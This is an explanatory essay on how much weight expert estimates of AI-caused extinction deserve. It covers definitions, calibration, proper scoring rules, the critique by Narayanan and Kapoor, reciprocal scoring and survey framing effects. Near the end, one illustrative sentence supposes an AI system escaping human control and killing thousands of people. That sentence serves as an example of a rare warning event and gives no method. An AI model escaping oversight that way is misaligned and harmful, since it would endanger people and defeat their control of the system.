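# How much weight a single expert's changing probability of AI catastrophe deserves

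## What experts say about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the terms needed to judge it

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers and executives who build AI have publicly given such estimates since at least 2023, usually as a single percentage. They disagree about which disasters count, and many don't specify a time period. The estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99%, and people sometimes revise theirs. Few people outside the field can check the reasoning behind an estimate, so governments, journalists and ordinary readers have to decide how much to trust the person who gives it.

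On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research into making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years, but gave no number. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three statements. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

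Politicians responded within days. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter calling on the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek a new multinational treaty on AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), was gathering senators in Washington for a briefing.

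Hubinger had qualified his estimate, but the qualification spread less widely than the number. In a follow-up that Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how such a system would kill everyone. So a listener who hears "more than 10%" cannot tell whether Hubinger thinks superintelligence is almost certain within ten years and usually survivable, or doubtful and usually fatal. Different news would be relevant to each of these beliefs.

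Amanda Shendruk, a journalist who thinks such estimates are worthless, quoted Hubinger correctly but then gave the wrong time span, restating his figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030" (Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Coxon had said "the end of the decade", but Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

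### One name for several different events

Most other well-known estimates are not comparable with Hubinger's, though they look it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his on a conference stage when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk gave a range at an investment summit in Riyadh (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published two figures the day after Coxon's resignation, when he joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, 2026). Yann LeCun, a sceptic and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave his number while he was at Meta. It appears in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*.

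| Speaker | Outcome | Time span | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | one year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
| Musk, October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | none given | 10% to 20% |
| LeCun, while at Meta | AI takes over or destroys humanity (TechRadar's gloss) | none given | below 0.01% |

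Christiano's figures, the most carefully stated of the five, are for people losing control of a superintelligence, not for extinction. He wrote that "most people could die" if that happened, so his probability of extinction within three years should be lower than 15%, though he did not say how much lower. His two figures together also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, the chance over the following two years is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first.

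Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". He was probably dividing the future into good and bad for a live audience, since the two figures taken literally leave no room for a mixed or mediocre outcome. He also said that he hates the term p(doom). It is unclear from his remark whether "really, really badly" includes a permanent dictatorship, or a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world.

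Musk's answers best show how much a p(doom) depends on the definition of doom. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, and in the same interview that the most likely outcome is an "age of amazing abundance". His p(doom) would be above one half if doom includes every loss of human control, but far lower if it means extinction. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said only that the risk was "not zero". When the interviewer then asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would finish humanity off, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The website that hosts the transcript nevertheless summarises him as having maintained the figure.

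LeCun has lately preferred not to give a probability. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers. Elsewhere he has said that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". To turn that comparison into a number, a reader would first need an estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

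That last remark comes from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which also explains that people mean different things by doom. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Lists of p(doom)s tend to omit this difference. Shendruk's own table gives Sam Altman of OpenAI ">0%", Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety ">80%" and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ">95%", with no column for the outcome or the date. Altman's entry is compatible with both of the others. Extreme values are also easy to misread, because figures that look alike can imply very different odds. Axios reports the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which implies a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding doom, while TechRadar reports it as 99.999999%, which implies one in a hundred million.

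Forecasting researchers avoid some of this by defining their terms in advance. Extinction strictly means the death of all humans, but forecasters need a threshold that can be checked, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on such risks set it at a world population below 5,000. The main forecasting studies define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Both are tail risks, which are outcomes with a low probability and a very large harm. Small differences in their probability matter a good deal. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

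### How a one-off event can have a probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that something will happen. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of heads in thousands of coin tosses, because nobody can repeat the coming decade many times and count how often humanity goes extinct.

We can put a number on such a belief by imagining an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red. We ask Hubinger whether drawing a red ball at random is more or less likely than AI killing everyone within ten years. If he says extinction is more likely, we add red balls and ask again; if he says the draw is, we take some away. When he can no longer choose, the share of red balls is his probability. This method doesn't require the event to happen repeatedly, only that a person can compare two uncertain things.

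Beliefs measured in this way still have to be consistent. Someone who gives 15% to a loss of control within three years cannot consistently give 10% to the same loss within five, because the longer period contains the shorter one. Similarly, extinction cannot be more likely than the death of most people. A listener can spot these errors without waiting for any outcome. Consistency proves little, though, since consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

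Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that a forecast of rain draws on physics and centuries of records, and that the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a hundred years of aviation data. Extinction by AI has no such baseline. She is right about that, and several of the people who give the numbers would agree with her. Christiano said his number expressed "subjective beliefs" and did not come from a model with "precise or stable estimates". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

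Her further claim, that the number carries no information because there is no data on extinctions, needs more support. Rain tomorrow is also a one-off event if described in enough detail. Weather forecasters can draw on many similar days, while AI researchers have only loosely similar cases, such as earlier technologies, accidents with present systems, and the pace of progress. Researchers can test how much people learn from loosely similar cases by using questions that do get answered.

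Without a baseline, a probability estimate should change more readily with new evidence. Suppose one engineer says 10% because 100 of 1,000 similar machines have failed, and another says 10% because she has no idea and 10% feels about right. The two figures may call for the same action today, but one more failure should barely change the first engineer's estimate and might change the second's a lot. Axios observed in September that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while the public heard it the way passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a 10% chance of catastrophe.

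### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

Forecasters who answer many questions leave a record that can be checked for calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen.

Calibration is easy to mistake for skill in general. Take 100 days on which it rains 20 times, and three forecasters:

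- Ana says 20% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today.
- Ben says 50% on each of the 20 wet days and 40% on each of the 80 dry ones. He separates wet from dry without a single mistake, but his calibration is terrible: his 50% always happens and his 40% never does.
- Carla says 60% on 20 days, 12 of them wet, and 10% on the other 80, 8 of them wet. She is calibrated like Ana, and her forecasts also tell people something about the particular day.

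The ability that Ben has and Ana lacks is called discrimination. A listener who knows Ben's record can correct his numbers by reading 50% as "certain" and 40% as "never", but no correction can make Ana's numbers informative about a particular day. Experts on AI could have either problem. A researcher might rank dangers in the right order but greatly overestimate all of their probabilities, or have a sensible average level of worry but no idea which danger is most likely.

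Both properties describe a set of forecasts. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a single forecast about one event, so on its own it is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. Any evidence about his calibration has to come from his other forecasts or from the track record of people like him.

### Experts on the subject and experts at forecasting

"People like him" could mean domain experts or superforecasters. Hubinger, Christiano and LeCun are domain experts, whom others consult for their knowledge of AI, whatever their record at prediction. A superforecaster is someone chosen for a record of accurate short-run forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics, who may know little about machine learning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues brought the term into use through the forecasting tournaments they ran in the 2010s.

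Domain experts have one clear advantage here, since those who work at AI companies see models the public does not. But experts still disagree despite their knowledge of the subject. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of research, yet the lower end of Hinton's range is at least a thousand times LeCun's old figure.

Insiders have interests too, though it is less obvious than it seems which way these bias their estimates. LeCun says that the heads of AI companies have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", and Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. By contrast, Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more frightened in private. Marks likewise wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. Selection also matters, since people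 who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Superforecasters are mostly free of these pressures, but they may lack intuition for a technology with no close precedent, and their track records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

### What the listener has to work out

Gowers is a good example of someone who hears such estimates and has to judge them. He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had noticed that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years "is not an extreme position". Someone in his place first needs to know whether such a number is reliable, meaning that the people who state it have shown that their probabilities match events on questions that can be checked.

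Experts also revise their estimates. Christiano wrote in September that he "now" sees a meaningful risk in the very near term, citing the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. An expert's figure may change because of evidence the listener has not seen, but it may also change because the expert is using a different definition of "doom", considering a different time span, or in a different mood that day. A listener who reacts to every change will react to these differences as well as to new evidence.

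Finally, listeners usually hear from several experts, so they have to decide how much each new estimate adds to the ones they have already heard, and how much all of them together should change what they believed before. A simple average of Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's 0.01% is about 5%, a figure neither of them has endorsed, and Shendruk would say that averaging turns many baseless numbers into one. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at the same company, where they could see much of the same research and hear much of the same talk, so their views may not be three separate pieces of evidence.

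## Whether a stated extinction probability can be scored

Weather services check their forecasters by comparing each stated probability with what happened and averaging the results over many days. The same method works for forecasts of elections and oil prices. Applying it to Hubinger's 10% raises several problems, only some of which can be fixed.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The two most common rules are penalties, so a lower score is better. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

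- The Brier score is (p − y)².
- The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first proper scoring rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". A penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) fails this test. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance, and says so, expects to lose 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she says 0% instead, she expects to lose only 0.1, so she does better by misstating her belief.

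A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to do better by stating something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. To check Brier's rule, suppose the forecaster believes q and states p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, which depends only on how uncertain she is about the event. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating what she believes. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a contest for AI forecasters, uses this result to argue for Brier scores over trading profits, because a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certainties without predicting anything well.

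The log score is strictly proper too. The expected penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q.

Here is how a 1% forecast and a 10% forecast of the same event do under each rule:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
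|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

A forecaster who says 1% scores slightly better than one who says 10% each time the event doesn't happen, and much worse when it does. Over many such events, the 10% forecaster comes out ahead on the Brier score if more than 5.5% of them happen, and on the log score if more than about 4% do. If exactly 5% happen, the 1% forecaster wins on the Brier score and the 10% forecaster wins on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that the true probability is best under every proper rule, but two imperfect forecasters can rank differently under different proper rules, even with infinite data.

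The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for tiny probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a one in a thousand chance and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, while their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for this reason. One drawback is that anyone who says 0% and turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset.

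Capping the penalty solves that problem but creates another. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the log score stops being proper if the scorer treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Someone who believes the probability is 0.01% then gets the same penalty if the event happens whether she says 0.01% or zero, and a slightly smaller penalty for saying zero if it doesn't, so she should say zero. LeCun's old figure for AI doom was also below 0.1%.

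### What survival can show

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so a stated extinction probability can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. This removes the forecaster's incentive to report what she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier penalty is (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever she believes. The same is true of the log score. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore always say that extinction is impossible.

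We can at least score forecasts if humanity survives, but survival is weak evidence for choosing between moderate ones. Suppose humanity is still here when Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance had given survival 90%, and one who gave extinction 0.1% had given survival 99.9%. Survival therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. A listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by 52.6% to 47.4%. If both repeated their forecasts every decade and humanity kept surviving, the odds would take about 290 years to reach twenty to one.

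More extreme forecasts are easier to test. If the decade passed without extinction, a person who had given extinction a 99% chance in that period would have assigned survival about one hundredth of the probability that the 0.1% forecaster did. But this test requires a deadline, and Yudkowsky's ">95%" appears in Shendruk's list without one.

Forecasts of catastrophe are easier to score than forecasts of extinction because there would be survivors to score them. If 10% of people died within five years, the other 90% could penalise the forecasters who had called it unlikely. But both kinds of forecast are hard to score if the event doesn't happen, since a few decades without a catastrophe barely distinguish a forecaster who said 10% from one who said 0.1%.

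### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should disregard these probabilities altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can give a sceptic only three reasons to believe a probability: past frequencies, a theory, or a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

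Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar events to count. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city. The choice of class is always partly a matter of intuition, but for cars it might change the estimate by only about 20%. Finding a suitable class is harder for political events. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone had no precedent, though Tetlock has pointed out that it still belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that the problem is much harder still for AI extinction. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

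A good theory can make up for missing precedents. No human has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Physicists can also estimate, partly from nuclear tests, how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives a defensible probability. For AI the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

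This leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a track record. They have three objections to relying on it. The first is that skill may not carry over: if someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens will land within a year, nobody should start preparing. The second is that long-run forecasts take too long to check. The third is statistical, and the most interesting, because it would apply even to a forecaster with an enormous record. They argue that a record is "insensitive to overestimation of tail risks", so a person could be excellent on everyday questions and still put one-in-a-million dangers at 1%, and no scoring rule would adequately penalise her.

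titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He says 5% because he feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, so his answer is too high by a factor of about 700.

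Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, because of who chooses to work on AI and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a community. They add that the log score penalizes a mistaken forecast of zero so severely that an unsure forecaster should rationally report the higher end of her range.

That last claim is wrong for a proper score, as they partly concede in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Her best report is the average, about 3.4%. This may look inflated because it's well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it's also well below the top of her range. She should use the same 3.4% if she had to bet on the event. Selection and group loyalty are better reasons to expect inflation, though they don't show how large it is.

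### How many forecasts would expose an inflated tail

The statistical objection includes a calculation that can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states it, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions each forecaster must answer before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

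G's floor is ε = 0.01. When a question's true probability t is below ε, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (ε − t)². On all other questions, F and G score the same. Averaged over every question, G's disadvantage is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. With the log score, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Detecting these tiny gaps requires distinguishing them from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of scores across questions at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard error of √(0.1/N). This must be much smaller than the gap, so N has to grow with the inverse square of the gap. Dropping the constants, they get 1/ε⁴ questions for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a hundred million and a trillion respectively. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

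The algebra is right, but keeping the constants raises the number of questions needed. The exact variances are 0.25 for the log score and about 0.04 for the Brier score. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the gap must be 1.645 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. That takes about two billion questions with the log score and two trillion with the Brier score.

Almost all of this difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. One of them may get luckier events, and the calculation needs billions of questions to average that luck away. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard method, which avoids this problem by having competing forecasters predict the same events and then comparing their penalties. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also cheat. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone with an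 average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering would worsen her average.

When F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. They give identical answers to 99 questions in every 100, so the difference between their penalties on those is exactly zero. On the remaining question, G usually does slightly worse because the event doesn't happen, and occasionally does much better because it does. With the log score, the variance of this difference is also about ε²/4, the same as its average. The number of questions needed is therefore

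N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

With the Brier score, the average difference is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. The log score no longer has the advantage it had in the original calculation.

Only about 1,080 of those 108,000 questions have true probabilities below 1%. The others don't help catch G, so an organiser who wanted to do that would leave them out.

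| What F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, constants ignored | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The bottom row slightly understates how many questions are needed. It relies on a bell-curve approximation of the scores, which is rough when only five or six of the thousand events will happen. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 1,400 questions, which a large tournament could still ask.

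Large errors take even fewer questions to detect. If events have a true probability of one in a million, and one forecaster says so while another always says 1%, then after 300 questions, almost certainly with no event among them, the evidence favours the first by twenty to one. Telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, though, would take hundreds of thousands of questions. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with suitable scores.

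For a yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold, a wrong probability always has a worse expected score than the correct one, and the only difficulty is how many questions it takes to detect the difference. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scores can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in the tails of two forecasts. That theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because it concerns the far end of a forecast of a whole distribution, such as every possible death toll from next year's floods.

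So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect a habit of inflating small probabilities, though they are right that existing records mostly haven't revealed one. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the intelligence-funded tournaments in which superforecasters became known used questions that experts had placed between 10% and 90%. F and G would give the same answer to every such question, so no number of them could distinguish the two. Tetlock and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their methods for selecting and training forecasters worked for tail risks, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall towards zero as events got rarer.

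The paired comparison helps with rare but observable events, such as bank failures, eruptions or large industrial accidents. The questions should also be nearly independent. If one war would trigger fifty of the events, the scorer learns little more from all fifty than from one. A researcher who repeatedly says 2% for things that happen once in ten thousand times habitually overestimates rare events, and listeners can discount her p(doom) accordingly.

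None of this scores the p(doom) itself. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and someone can be excellent at forecasting bank failures while having a mistaken theory of superintelligence. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted under researchers' direction, likewise says that forecasters may be well calibrated on next year's test results but badly calibrated on when AI will match humans. It cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

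### Replies from forecasters, and what a government owes its citizens

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers usually use vague words instead, which are no better founded and harder to check. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but negligible could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, which would justify very different budgets. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class or a track record.

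Another part of the reply is that numbers make changes visible. In December 2021 Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. In the same weeks, newspapers and officials described an invasion as anything from a distinct possibility to something that would not happen. On this view, people who state probabilities about AI should lose some credibility on its dangers if its progress repeatedly surprises them.

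This is a good defence of stating numbers, but it gives less support to the claim that anybody should believe them. The Ukraine question had a clear answer within weeks, and Metaculus has years of resolved questions about politics and war, but no p(doom) has a comparable record. Being right about the pace of AI progress is relevant evidence, but two people can agree about the pace and still give probabilities that AI kills everyone that differ by a factor of a thousand.

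Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on whether forecasts are accurate. They hold that a liberal democracy may not restrict anyone's liberty because of a disputed belief that a reasonable citizen could reject. A government that bans companies from releasing their AI models openly has to justify the ban to those who lose by it, and they don't have to accept "this person is usually right" as a justification. The argument would hold even if someone did pass a test with 1,400 rare events. Because it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor feel entitled to examine the reasons for overestimating the risk and set aside the reasons for underestimating it.

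This principle is reasonable for coercive laws, but it can't remove probabilities from policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments rightly don't worry much about alien invasions, but nobody has a track record of predicting those either. The judgement that they are too unlikely to matter is, in effect, a subjective probability. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Nassim Taleb, who had criticised their forecasting tournaments for neglecting extreme events. No society has the resources to prepare for every catastrophe that somebody can describe, so officials have to decide how implausible a story must be before they ignore it.

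### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when a question won't have a verifiable answer for decades, or ever. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The results are available as soon as both teams have finished.

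Karger and colleagues use an example to show how rewarding agreement could encourage truthful forecasts. Three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search leads to 100 million, and serious work leads to 500 million. All three could settle on any of these numbers, and nobody would gain by deviating alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the others can match her only by doing it too. This assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

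That last condition matters most. In the formal version, each forecaster gathers information that is noisy but right on average, and more effort reduces the noise. If everyone's information is off in the same direction, they will still agree and collect the prize, but the organiser will get an estimate that is off by their shared error. Two teams of AI safety researchers might converge on 20% and two teams of sceptics on 0.01%, all with excellent scores.

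The best evidence for the method is an experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly offered one group a prize for accuracy, another a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third a prize by lottery. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the matching group and −0.34 in the lottery group. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured the accuracy group.

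Trying to predict good forecasters' answers made people about as accurate as trying to predict the events themselves. But the participants were guessing the answers of a known elite, not those of another team doing the same thing. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore classifies the experiment as closer to a test of proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. The questions were also ordinary, with relevant data easy to find online, so effort brought people closer to the answer.

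A second study used two real teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how many fewer would die under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September 2021. Agreement between the teams evidently didn't keep them from greatly underestimating deaths. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

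Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions behind reciprocal scoring hold for AI risk, where more research doesn't reliably bring people closer to an answer. They also point out that a large 2022 tournament on existential risks, which used the method, has published its median estimates. Future participants can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly, which would produce agreement without new thinking. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, themselves write that it is critical for forecasters not to know in advance what the others will say, and that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

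### Scoring the events that come first

The other substitute is to score forecasts of earlier events that bear on the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose trees of such events. One example begins with whether AI will solve more than 70% of a set of programming problems by 2030, continues with whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045, and ends with an existential catastrophe by 2070. Forecasters give a probability for each branch, and the early branches resolve soon enough to be scored.

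Suppose, as a simplified example, that a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of passing some difficult test by 2030. She thinks the chance of extinction is 14% if it passes and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall figure must be 8%. In 2030 everyone will learn whether AI passed, and her figure should move to 14% or 2%. Her 50% forecast will count toward her track record, but nobody will know whether the 14% and 2%, which connect the test to extinction, were right.

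To choose good questions, the three researchers suggest dividing the gap between the extinction estimates on the two branches by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. A question about a baseball result would score close to zero, because it changes nobody's mind. The score is useful for finding out what people disagree about, but it measures how relevant forecasters believe an event to be, so a question could score very well because they share a mistaken theory. The researchers acknowledge that they have no objective way to check whether experts choose good warning signs, and that no one knows how quickly the link between early signs and later outcomes fades. In a made-up example, with figures they call "guesswork", they suppose that policies chosen with the whole approach would cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, compared with 8% if a policy-maker asked a trusted expert.

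Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones if the milestone is meaningful. When they wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think such exams reveal little about whether AI can replace workers, let alone threaten humanity. They prefer forecasts of economic and social effects, even though those are harder to define.

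Forecasters also face a trade-off between how informative an event would be and how often such events happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate this with war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of human extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes that kill a few sailors are at least a thousand times more likely but barely change the long-run risk. They advise looking for questions between these extremes. For AI, the most informative early event might be a system escaping human control and killing thousands of people, but a forecaster would need a very long time to build a record on events like that.

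## Experiments on how the question is asked: small probabilities, ranges and single figures

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risks, also put some of the tournament's questions to the public, recruiting several hundred college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked the same group again in a different format, the median fell to one in 30 million.

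*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, described what changed the second time people were asked. Before answering, they read a list of known probabilities. A fair coin lands tails one time in two, a person's lifetime chance of dying by lightning is about one in 300,000, and a random newborn has about a one in ten million chance of becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

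| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answer about AI is 600,000 times lower than the first, although the new format gave people no information about AI. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a one in 30 million chance means about 270.

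The survey changed both the unit and the examples at once, so it can't show that the second answer is people's real view or that percentages inflate estimates in general. The institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, "one in ten million" would mean something like "as unlikely as anything you've shown me". The original 2% may have meant much the same, since it's nearly the bottom of a scale that people read as running from 1 to 100.

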